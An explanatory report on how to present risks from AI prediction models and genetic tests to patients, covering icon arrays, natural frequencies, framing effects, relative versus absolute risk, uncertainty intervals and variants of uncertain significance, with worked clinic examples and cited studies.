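Icon arrays that show the whole group make a risk seem smaller than a number alone does. It isn't clear which impression is more accurate, because these studies measured how large the risk seemed to people, not whether their impression was accurate. But adding an icon array to a count doesn't seem to change people's impression of the risk, so an explainer who wants to inform people without pushing them can give both.

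In two experiments, people remembered risks better when icon arrays used human figures instead of blocks. People also find it easier to see which of two risks is larger when the colored figures are grouped together instead of scattered. There is little evidence that animating the picture or letting people interact with it helps. In one experiment, people who had to draw the risk themselves on a screen were worse at choosing the therapy with the lowest risk than people who saw an ordinary icon array.

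In two studies, bar charts made risks look larger than icon arrays did. Bar charts are still useful for comparing treatments, and people seem to prefer them to icon arrays for showing differences between risks. The explainer should write the numbers on the bars and check that the axis starts at zero. In one experiment, people had more trouble finding the largest and smallest values on a chart whose axis started at 400.

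### Natural frequencies

*Natural frequencies* replace percentages with counts of people from one whole group, such as 18 of the 116 flagged. The group includes people with and without the condition, so the counts already reflect how common it is. Some writers use the term for any count, but Ancker and colleagues use it only for a series of counts from the same group, the meaning relevant to explaining a test or a flag. The Making Numbers Meaningful team was still preparing its article on this kind of problem in early 2025, so the best evidence comes from separate experiments.

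Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015), in *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, gave two such problems to 259 German school students aged 16 to 18. One was about breast cancer screening. In the percentage version, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. The students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

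In the natural frequency version, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 80 out of 1,030 (80 + 950), or about 7.8%. The percentage version takes several multiplications and a division, but with natural frequencies a student only has to pick out the relevant numbers and add two of them.

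The second problem had the same structure but was about students who take economics. Each participant solved one problem with percentages and the other with natural frequencies. Some also saw a diagram, either a table that sorted people by condition and test result or a tree that split the whole group into branches. The figures below combine both problems.

| | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
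|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 2% | 26% |
| With a table or tree | 6% | 51% |
| Average | 5% | 42% |

Tables and trees worked about equally well, but only when they contained natural frequencies. Familiarity can't explain this, because the students had learned at school to draw trees with probabilities and had never used trees with natural frequencies.

The participants were teenagers on the academic track who solved problems on paper with no time limit and nothing at stake. Patients who left school early might do worse, and patients who care about the answer might try harder. The marking was also strict. In the screening problem, only answers from 7% to 8% counted as correct, so a student who answered 10% would have been marked wrong, just like one who answered 80%, despite understanding the situation much better.

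Other groups show a similar benefit, though its size varies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, compared with 19.7% with percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* gives a lower success rate in its title, so presenting counts does not ensure that most people can solve these problems. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from percentages, but 87% could after learning to turn them into natural frequencies.

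But the explainer can work out the answer beforehand and tell the patient, and Trevena and colleagues note that a percentage or an ordinary count is then enough. Natural frequencies are still useful for showing where the answer comes from. A patient who has heard that a model catches 90% of cases may not believe that most of the people it flags are healthy, and natural frequencies show how both can be true.

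### Three ways to say 16%

At the clinic in the earlier example, about 16% of the people the model flags have the condition. An explainer could put this in three ways.

| Format | What to say or show | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "About 16% of the people this model flags here have the condition." | The person wants one number, or needs to compare it with another risk |
| Natural frequencies | "Of every 1,000 people here, 20 have the condition. The model flags 18 of them, but it also flags 98 people who don't have it. So 18 of the 116 people it flags have the condition." | The person asks how an accurate model can be wrong so often, or thinks that a flag means they are ill |
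| Icon array | "Here are 100 people the model has flagged. The 16 dark ones have the condition and the other 84 don't." | The person finds numbers hard, or wants something to take home |

Using plain circles, the icon array would look like this:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
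○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

For most people, a sensible default is to say "16 in 100" and show the picture. The explainer can give the natural frequencies if someone asks where the 16 comes from, since they contain several numbers and are hard to follow by ear. These suggestions fit the evidence, but that evidence comes from research on medical tests and treatments, not from a trial with AI flags.

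### What low numeracy changes

*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers. People with low numeracy have more trouble finding the right figure on a page and comparing it with another. Bonner and colleagues also cite evidence that these people see a risk as larger when it is given as a count than when it is given as a percentage, although most people don't seem to. An explainer who switches between the two formats could therefore leave a patient with low numeracy thinking the risk has changed.

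Their main advice is to do the arithmetic for the person. If a treatment lowers a risk from 16 in 100 to 10 in 100, the explainer should say that 6 fewer people in 100 would be affected. Pictures can also help, because they let people count instead of calculate. *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* (Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues, 2021) argues that even children can solve problems like the mammogram one if they can count icons and understand which ones to count.

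People with low numeracy may also need help to tell whether a number is good or bad. In one study, labels such as "poor" and "excellent" helped them use figures about the quality of care and rely less on their mood. But labels can also exaggerate, since people react more strongly to a test result with a word like "abnormal" attached than to the number alone.

AI tools often have such labels built in, like the red area on the Berlin kidney tool. The cut-offs differ between tools, so the explainer should give the number with the label.

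The advice on numeracy has weaker support than the advice on formats. Ancker and colleagues did not analyze their findings by numeracy or education because there were too few comparable papers. Many of the studies had tested undergraduates or other educated people, so explainers can't assume that a format suits a patient with little schooling just because its overall grade is strong.

### Model outputs and spoken explanations

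Few studies have tested how to explain a model's output to a patient. Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Risky business*, searched for research on how health care providers communicate the results of predictive models and found only ten studies that met their criteria, half of them on cardiovascular risk. They counted simple formulas as well as complex models, but excluded research that was only about genetic counseling. They searched in November 2019, so they missed later studies.

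In one of the ten studies, 25 primary care patients thought aloud while using heart-risk calculators, and they needed reference points to make sense of their scores. Another study tested a tool for deciding on clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. The 14 patients and relatives seemed to understand the chances better from pictures, and the researchers noted that severe stress made risks harder to take in.

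In a third study, which came closer to the work of an explainer, 95 people with type 2 diabetes estimated their risk of heart disease and stroke, and then a research nurse went through a calculator's results with them. They saw percentages, bar charts, smiley faces and pie charts. Walsh and colleagues report that this corrected the patients' misperceptions. The session may have reduced the errors, but it can't have removed them, because the reported estimates were 2 to 30 times the actual risk, and that range includes what patients understood after the session and what they recalled six weeks later.

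Better communication may not improve health either. When lay health workers phoned and wrote to patients who might benefit from cholesterol-lowering drugs, more of them discussed treatment with their doctors. Most of these discussions did not lead to a prescription, and a year later the patients' cholesterol was not significantly lower than a control group's.

Research on formats also assumes that the number is right. Researchers testing ways to present a 5% risk can stipulate that the risk is 5%, but a model's estimate of 5% may be badly calibrated for the particular patient. A clear icon array of a wrong number will mislead people more than a confusing one, so the explainer has to check the number before deciding how to display it.

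Most of the experiments used text or pictures on paper or on a screen, which people can look at again. In a conversation, the patient has to remember the first number while listening to the second. The explainer can make up for this by writing the numbers down or pointing to a printed icon array. A confused patient can also say so in a conversation, an advantage that few of these experiments tested.

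Explainers should also be careful about mentioning other patients. There is moderate evidence that a story about someone who suffered a bad outcome makes that outcome seem more likely, even when people also see the correct number. If the transplant doctor mentions another man whose line turned red and who lost his kidney a month later, the patient will probably think his own risk is higher, although the story gives him no information about it.

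## How framing changes decisions

An explainer with a correct number and a clear format still has to decide which outcome to mention. If 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, 10 die, and people often react differently to these two descriptions. This is a *framing effect*, a change in judgment caused by wording the same facts differently.

### Surgery or radiation

In the best-known medical experiment on framing, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients would survive, and others read how many would die.

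| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 survive, 10 die | 100 survive, none die |
| By one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| By five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery is riskier at first but better in the long run. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, overall, 75% of participants chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues thought that the gap between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the gap between 100 and 90 survivors.

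In McNeil and colleagues' study, all three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive in the survival version. *Puzzle*, an online account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that 84% of the doctors chose surgery in one version and 50% in the other. It calls the doctors surgeons and doesn't name the study, so these figures are less reliable.

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the death figures. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment, but a reader may add the figures and get 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. When they repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81% chose surgery in the survival version and only 20% in the mortality version. They then told other students that 10 patients would die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The effect disappeared,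 with 73% choosing surgery in the survival version and 71% in the mortality version.

Part of the most famous framing effect in medicine may come from an arithmetic mistake. That part may not have been large in the original result, since the effect in Milan was more than three times as big. Misreading also can't explain framing effects from a single number, such as "10% die", because readers have nothing to add up. The mistake is easy to prevent, and explainers who describe deaths over time should say how many *more* people die in each period.

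### Chances of success and chances of failure

Most framing experiments are simpler than the lung cancer one. In the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker and colleagues report 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working. In all 11, the outcome seemed more likely when people read the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. The evidence for bad outcomes is weaker. In four of eight findings, a disease or side effect seemed more likely when people read the chance of getting it instead of the chance of avoiding it. The other four showed no effect.

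Positive wording can make a therapy more or less attractive depending on what it describes, so explainers can't avoid influencing people just by choosing it. People are more willing to choose a therapy when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. But the effect reverses when the message describes an improvement. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found that a therapy is more attractive when described as one that "reduces the chance of death from 10% to 5%" than as one that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. This is probably because halving a small number looks more impressive than slightly increasing a large one.

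### Relative and absolute risk

If a drug lowers someone's risk from 2% to 1%, the *absolute* reduction is 1 percentage point and the *relative* reduction is 50%. These two figures contain different information, unlike survival and mortality percentages, where subtracting one from 100 gives the other. "This drug halves your risk" is true if the risk falls from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, and also if it falls from 2 in a million to 1 in a million.

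Doctors respond strongly to how a drug's benefit is described. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years to prevent death from heart disease. When asked if they would take it to reduce their risk by 50%, 68% said yes. When asked if they would take it to increase their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% said yes, although the drug was equally effective. The second question used absolute figures instead of a relative one, but it also described the chance of avoiding death instead of the risk of dying, so the two effects can't be separated. However, in 14 of 17 findings from Benda and colleagues, people were more inclined to act when given a relative reduction than when given the risks before and after treatment.

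The model at the general clinic in the earlier example shows how much room this leaves an explainer. About 2% of people there have the condition, compared with about 16% (18 of 116) of those the model flags. All of these statements are true:

| What the explainer could say | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "You have almost eight times the average risk." | 15.5% ÷ 2% |
| "You are almost 70 times as likely to have it as someone the model didn't flag." | 18 of 116, compared with 2 of 884 |
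| "The flag raises your risk by about 14 percentage points." | 15.5% − 2% |
| "Your chance of not having it has gone from 98% to about 84%." | The same change, described by the people who are healthy |
| "Of every 100 people the model flags, 84 don't have it." | 98 of 116 |

A patient who hears only that the risk is almost eight times the average may assume the worst, and one who hears only about the 84 healthy people may skip a test they need. The figure of 70 is the most misleading, since most flagged people are healthy and the figure is so large mainly because the condition is very rare among people the model doesn't flag.

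### Which effects reach behavior

Framing clearly changes how people judge a risk and what they say they would do, but there is much less evidence about how it affects what they actually do.

| Wording | How likely or effective something seems | What people intend to do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success or of failure | Strong evidence of an effect for good outcomes, moderate for bad ones | Strong evidence of an effect | Only one usable finding, which was self-reported |
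| Relative or absolute change | Strong evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective | Strong evidence that relative figures make people more inclined to act | Rarely measured |

The few studies that followed people for longer give some reason to doubt that wording has lasting effects. Benda and colleagues describe one that gave people information about the benefits and harms of bowel cancer screening in either numbers or words. Both groups were about equally likely to have been screened six months later. In another, the type of graphic patients saw made no difference to whether they kept to a lifestyle change or took their medication over three months.

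*Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* (Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies on heart risk and found that behavior changed most when people learned the results of their own heart or artery scans. But four of the five quantitative studies of scans had no control group. A scan also gives people new information, so its effect isn't a framing effect.

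A framing effect on habits such as diet and exercise has months to wear off. There may be no such delay when a patient agrees to surgery at the end of an appointment, and a judge who reads a risk score may rule the same day. In these cases, framing that changes what people intend could easily change what happens.

### Risk scores in court and psychiatry

The wording of a risk also affects experts outside general medicine. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes an experiment in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged how likely a patient was to commit violence within six months of leaving a psychiatric hospital. Some read that 20 out of every 100 such patients commit a violent act, and others read that 20% do. Those who read the count saw the patient as more dangerous.

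The evidence on health risks is different from the evidence on violence risk, because percentages and counts out of 100 seem equally worrying when the risk is to health. One possible reason is that "20 out of every 100 patients" makes people picture 20 violent individuals, while "20%" doesn't. A format that is harmless in health leaflets may not be harmless when explainers work with courts or psychiatric hospitals.

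The same choice of wording arises with pretrial risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants with a certain score miss a court date, compared with 5 of every 100 with the lowest score. A report could say that a defendant with the higher score is four times as likely to miss court as the lowest-risk group, or that the defendant has an 80% chance of turning up. The medical experiments suggest that a judge would be more inclined to release the defendant after reading the second description. This extrapolation may not hold, because judges see many such scores and may learn what they mean.

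If 20 of 100 defendants with the same score miss court, the prosecutor can stress those 20 and the defense lawyer can stress the 80 who turn up. A probation officer's report may be the only account of the score that the judge reads closely, so it should give both numbers and the comparison group. The defendant should hear the same version as the judge.

### Describing the AI's own accuracy

A model's performance can be framed too, since an AI that is 80% accurate is wrong 20% of the time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether this wording affects how much people rely on the AI. They asked 175 university students to act as clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An invented AI suggested an answer for each of the 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same mix of cells.

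| What students read about the AI | Their error rate on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The difference between the error wording and the accuracy wording was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents the error wording as more protective. The only significant difference was between students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong and students who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples classified with the AI's help. Neither wording made students noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right. This is encouraging for calibrated trust, although the task was easy enough that most students could see the right answer themselves.

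Knowing how often the AI was wrong wasn't enough to keep students from following its wrong suggestions. Those who read nothing about its accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Yet they had followed its wrong suggestions most often. In a later experiment, a general warning about AI errors helped, but warned students who used the AI still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

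Earlier research also suggests that giving a performance figure may matter more than how it is framed. Vicente and Matute report that Kim and Song found no difference between "80% accuracy" and "a 20% error rate". Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, instead report that Kim and Song's participants were more willing to accept the AI's advice after the accuracy wording. In both accounts, people accepted the advice most readily when they had no performance figure.

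People's stated trust is a poor guide to how they will act on a reframed figure. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people to choose one of three AI systems for an organization. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Describing performance as accuracy or as errors changed how trustworthy people thought their chosen system was, but not which system they chose. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) tested positive and negative descriptions of an AI that helped consumers with electricity tariffs, and also found that the wording affected trust and reliance independently.

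Making an AI's accuracy figure easier to understand may not help people rely on the AI appropriately. Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and colleagues explained an AI's accuracy through familiar analogies before people used it to make predictions about loans. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the AI too little, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability.

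Telling a flagged patient at the general clinic that the model is "wrong 10% of the time" sounds more cautious than saying it is "90% accurate", but it can mislead the patient just as much. The explainer should instead say that the model is wrong about 84 of every 100 people it flags.

### What an explainer can do

The easiest precaution is to give both frames, for example by saying that about 16 of every 100 flagged people have the condition and 84 don't. This makes it harder to overlook either group, but the Making Numbers Meaningful findings don't show that the two frames cancel each other out. The order may still matter, since there is weak evidence that people worry more about side effects when they read about the benefits first. Giving every figure twice would overload many people, so it makes sense to do this only for the one or two numbers the decision depends on.

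Comparisons should give absolute figures first. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people find it easier to calculate a difference from counts out of 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". A relative figure can follow, because "almost eight times the average" helps show that the flag is informative.

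The wording of absolute figures can also influence people. They worry less about a side effect when they read that a drug causes it in 3 more people per 100, on top of the 10 who would have it anyway, than when they compare 13 in 100 with the drug to 10 in 100 without it. The time period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year sounds negligible but adds up to about 3% over 30 years.

A clinic can also write a short script for each model so that patients don't hear different versions depending on who is working that day. For a flagged patient at the general clinic, it might be:

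"Of every 100 people who come to this clinic, about 2 have this condition. Of every 100 people the model flags, about 16 have it and 84 don't. So the flag makes it more likely that you have the condition, but you probably don't. Another test would tell us more."

Any bias in a script reaches every patient, and a script can't control an explainer's tone of voice or answers to questions. A patient may well ask what most people do, and Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that hearing what most others chose makes people more inclined to choose it too. The explainer can answer honestly but should also explain why some people decide differently. Someone also has to revise the script when the model or the clinic's patients change.

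### The objection that no frame is neutral

One could object that trying to avoid framing is futile, because every description emphasizes something. Even "16 have it and 84 don't" mentions the sick people first, and a script only replaces the explainer's frame with the clinic's.

Listeners may also have good reason to react to a frame. Macchi and Zulato draw on research showing that people take in what a speaker implies as well as the literal words. A doctor who says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, may be hinting that the operation is a bad idea. If doctors usually choose their words this way, a patient who becomes more cautious is responding to real information.

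No wording is perfectly neutral, but some wordings leave out much more than others, so an explainer can still improve on a bare relative risk. A patient who hears only "almost eight times the average risk" can't tell whether the risk is 16% or 0.016%. Wording it as "2 in 100 on average, 16 in 100 among people the model flags" gives the patient the absolute risk and enough information to work out the relative one.

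Choosing whether to present survival or mortality figures is harder, because each can be worked out from the other. The explainer can check whether the wording is driving the decision. If a patient chooses surgery after hearing that 90 of 100 people survive, the explainer can mention that 10 die and ask whether the patient would still choose it. If not, the patient needs more time to think about what matters to them, such as living longer or avoiding an early death. If the explainer thinks surgery is a bad idea, it is better to say so and explain why than to hint at it by mentioning only the deaths, because the patient can question a stated opinion.

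## Explaining how uncertain a prediction is

Wording such as "16 have it and 84 don't" keeps an explainer from slanting a risk, but it doesn't show how uncertain the 16 is. The estimate may come from the records of 40,000 people or of 500, and the patient may be unlike any of them. Genetic counselors face an extreme version of this problem when a laboratory finds a variant that nobody can yet interpret.

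### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that the transplant patient's score corresponds to a 30% risk of losing the kidney within a year. His doctor could have three different doubts about it, and each needs its own explanation. (The figures are invented.)

| Source of doubt | What the doctor could say | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | "About 30 of every 100 patients with your score lose the kidney within a year. I can't tell whether you'll be one of them." | Time, or a new test that separates the 30 from the 70 |
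| The estimate | "The 30 is a best guess. With more records it might turn out to be 20 or 40." | More data |
| Whether the model suits this patient | "You take a drug that none of those patients took, so the score may be wrong for you." | Data on similar patients, or other evidence such as a biopsy |

Trevena and colleagues call chance in the outcome *aleatory* uncertainty, and doubt about the estimate *epistemic* uncertainty or *ambiguity*. Whether the model suits the patient is part of the doubt about the estimate, but it deserves separate attention because data from thousands more ordinary patients won't settle it. The software may also have no field for the new drug, and then only someone who knows the patient can notice the problem.

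These doubts are easy to confuse. An estimate of 50% is precise if about half of several thousand similar patients lost the kidney, but a patient may take it for a guess. A figure of 4% sounds much more exact but may rest on two cases out of 50.

### A range for the 1,000 people

The 16% in the earlier example depends on 20 of every 1,000 people at the clinic having the condition. Suppose the clinic's records are incomplete, and the true number could be from 10 to 40, a base rate of 1% to 4%. The model still flags 90% of people with the condition and 10% of those without it.

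| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition, out of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| All flagged | 108 | 116 | 132 |
| Share of flagged people who have the condition | 8% | 16% | 27% |

At the low end the calculation is 9 / (9 + 99), or 8.3%, and at the high end it is 36 / (36 + 96), or 27.3%. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of true cases, which quadruples. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is healthy in all three scenarios.

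An explainer could tell a flagged person that about 16 of every 100 flagged people have the condition, but that the true number could be as low as 8 or as high as 27. How much to say about this range depends on the decision the person faces. A harmless blood test makes sense at either 8% or 27%, so a brief mention of the uncertainty is enough. If the next step is a risky biopsy that the person would accept only if their chance of having the condition were above 20%, the uncertainty matters a great deal because 20% falls within the range, and the clinic should try to find out its base rate before the person decides.

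This range accounts for only one source of uncertainty. If the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags could also be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the range would widen to about 6% to 43%. Combining the extreme values exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, since both estimates would have to be wrong in ways that push the result in the same direction.

### Ranges for one person's prediction

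Statisticians can also calculate a range for an individual. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that every model should come with one, though most tools show a single number. CRASH, which estimates the risk of death or severe disability six months after a head injury, is an exception. For an invented 54-year-old, it gives 59%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 48% to 69%. Every value in that interval is a high risk, so the uncertainty might not change what the doctor or the family decides.

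The most widely applicable method is *bootstrapping*. Statisticians draw patients at random from the original records, putting each one back after the draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The statisticians rebuild the model from this sample and recalculate the same person's risk. They repeat this a thousand or more times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A wide interval means the original estimate depended heavily on which patients happened to be in the records.

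Riley and colleagues examined the uncertainty of individual predictions from two models that estimate the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one from the records of 40,830 patients and the other from only 500 of those patients. The model built from 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the person's risk could plausibly be fairly low or very high.

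Uncertainty intervals are usually wider for people from groups that were rare in the data. Riley and colleagues cite a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were less certain for Black patients than for other groups.

The same interval can also matter to one patient and not to another. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, even a 10% risk may not make him want a biopsy. If he is 40 and healthy, he may want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

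A prediction can have a narrow interval and still be wrong. Bootstrapping shows how much the model would change with different patients from the same population, but the explainer's patients may come from another one. Riley and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer model that researchers checked against new patients. Among women with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence, the interval for the actual risk ran from about 25% to 45%, entirely above the model's estimate. This is another reason for a clinic to compare scores with its own patients' outcomes. The explainer can also put the results of that comparison simply, such as "of 100 women with your score, between 25 and 45 have a recurrence within five years."

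### What patient groups asked for

Riley and colleagues based their recommendation partly on conversations with groups of patients and members of the public. Members of groups advising on the data behind health AI said they would generally want to know how uncertain a prediction about them was, so they could weigh it against their options. A group concerned with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, wanted doctors to give the most likely outcome and how uncertain it is, and to use intervals when explaining why they recommend a treatment.

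One member of the sarcoma group recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable that could have been. This person thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment and would have given the family a chance to weigh its benefits against its side effects. They called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain, but accepted that some people would rather not know, especially if only one treatment is available.

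These are good reasons to have the interval ready, but they are weaker evidence about what most patients want, because people who join such groups are probably more interested in data than the average patient. Riley and colleagues don't recommend giving every patient an interval. Many people already find a single probability hard to understand, and some researchers think adding its uncertainty is an unnecessary complication. The explainer can start by asking, "Would it help to know how sure we are about this number?"

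### When the result has no known meaning

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is a genetic variant whose effect on disease risk is unknown. Finding one is the closest equivalent in genetics to a model being unable to give an answer. Under the usual guidelines, doctors should treat the patient as they would after a negative result, taking family history into account.

Patients may remember being told that a result was uncertain and still not believe it. For *The counselees' view of an Unclassified Variant in BRCA1/2*, Vos, Otten and colleagues (2008) interviewed 24 Dutch women an average of three years after they had learned of a variant of uncertain significance in one of the two main breast cancer genes. Sixteen (67%) correctly recalled that the counselor had described the result as uninformative, but 19 (79%) interpreted it as a genetic predisposition to cancer. When the interviewers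 pointed out the contradiction, some said they knew better than the counselor.

The women's decisions about surgery followed how they interpreted the result. Ten of the 19 who saw it as a predisposition had preventive surgery within a year, compared with none of the other five. What the women recalled made no difference to whether they had surgery. They rated their own understanding at 4.4 out of 5 on average, so asking whether they understood would not have revealed the problem.

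The counselors' letters may have contributed. Thirteen of the 24 letters called the variant a "mutation", and 21 listed the same options for managing risk that a woman with a harmful mutation would get. A woman who reads that her result means nothing, and then sees surgery listed as an option, could reasonably conclude that her counselor suspects the variant is harmful.

The women may still have been right about their risk. Most had already had cancer, and many had relatives with it, so some may well have had an inherited predisposition that the test couldn't identify. Their mistake was to treat the variant as evidence of a predisposition. Judging from the study's figures, all five women who saw the result as uninformative were among the seven whose counselors had also explained what their family history suggested. People may be less likely to read meaning into an uninformative result if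 they have a better explanation. But the study was very small, only about half of the women invited took part, and nine participants had since learned what their variant meant.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) as a negative result. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* reports that 7 of 17 Americans with a VUS described their result as negative, and that nobody who had only a VUS described it as positive. This is usually a safer error, since medical care should be the same for a VUS as for a negative result, but these patients may not realize that the laboratory could later reclassify the variant.

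### Surgery after an uncertain result

Explainers can misread uncertain results too. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed the surgeons of women with early breast cancer in Georgia and Los Angeles, and 377 replied. Among the surgeons who treated the most breast cancer patients, 24% said they managed a VUS in these genes the same way as a harmful mutation, compared with 50% of those who treated the fewest.

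The study is better known for its statistical estimate that 51% of women with a VUS who were otherwise at average risk of carrying a harmful mutation had both breasts removed. That seems high for an operation that does not help most women live longer. The estimate is for a typical patient who is white, over 50 and privately insured, and the same calculation gives 42% for women whose test found nothing. So most of the women with a VUS who had the operation might have had it anyway.

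Later research mostly found no extra surgery. *Uptake, Results, and Outcomes of Germline Multiple-Gene Sequencing* (Kurian, Ward and colleagues, 2018) used laboratory records, whereas the earlier study had relied on women's own reports. The largest study, *Utilization of Cancer Screening, Prevention, and Treatment in Women* (Nielsen, Russell and colleagues, 2025), used insurance claims. The exception is *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026), a study of patients at a single center in South Florida.

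| Study | Patients | Preventive or double mastectomy after a VUS | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues, 2017 | 666 tested women, about 9% of whom reported a VUS | 51% (average-risk women) | 42% |
| Kurian and colleagues, 2018 | 198 women with a VUS and 1,030 with a negative result | 30% | 35% |
| Nielsen and colleagues, 2025 | 22,699 women with breast cancer | No difference in surgery | |
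| Nunez and colleagues, 2026 | 326 women who could have kept the breast | 25% | 15% |

The results probably differ partly because the researchers used different methods to decide who had a VUS. The two studies by Kurian and colleagues surveyed women from the same regions in overlapping years, but only the later one checked the results with laboratories. If women who thought little of their VUS reported a negative result, as the 7 in 17 did, those who reported a VUS in the 2017 study may have been the women who took it most seriously. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 figures are estimates for one type of patient and the 2018 figures are averages for all patients.

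Nunez and colleagues limited their study to women who didn't medically need a mastectomy, which makes optional surgery easier to detect. Surgeons at their center often ordered the genetic tests themselves, and the researchers couldn't tell what anyone had told the patients about the results. After adjustment for age, cancer stage and other factors, the odds of having both breasts removed were 2.2 times as high with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), but the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 4.4. Only 23 women with a VUS had the operation. Eight of them had a variant in a gene linked to breast cancer, and seven of those eight had a significant family history of the disease, which could have influenced their choice.

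Makhnoon, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Use of breast surveillance*, found that women with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) had preventive mastectomies at about a sixth of the rate of women with harmful variants. So patients and doctors usually distinguish between the two. But the finding doesn't show whether a VUS leads to more surgery than a negative result.

The larger studies suggest that a VUS no longer leads to much additional surgery, at least in the United States. This is reassuring about the average patient but doesn't rule out individual misunderstandings like those in the Dutch interviews.

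Professionals also made mistakes when they described these studies. One study found that about half of the women with a VUS had both breasts removed. Conger (2017), in *Physicians' misunderstanding of genetic test results may hamper mastectomy decisions*, a Stanford news release, wrote instead that half of the women who had both breasts removed after testing had a VUS. In the study by Nunez and colleagues, 39.7% of the women who had both breasts removed had a VUS, as did 24.8% of those who kept the breast. The abstract similarly misreports these figures as the shares of women with a VUS and with a negative result who had the operation. Confusing a model's sensitivity with its positive predictive value is the same kind of mistake.

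### What to say about an unclear result

In *The Development and Evaluation of Novel Patient Educational Material*, Cragun, Dean and colleagues (2024) made a video and several handouts for people with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) in a cancer gene, after finding no published research on materials designed for these patients. The main message is that the VUS should not change anyone's medical care but that family history still can. Patients tend to merge telling relatives about the VUS with telling them about cancer in the family, but the materials treat these as separate decisions. They encourage patients to tell relatives about cancer in the family because it can affect the relatives' screening. They present telling relatives about the VUS as a matter of preference, and a handout lists the pros and cons.

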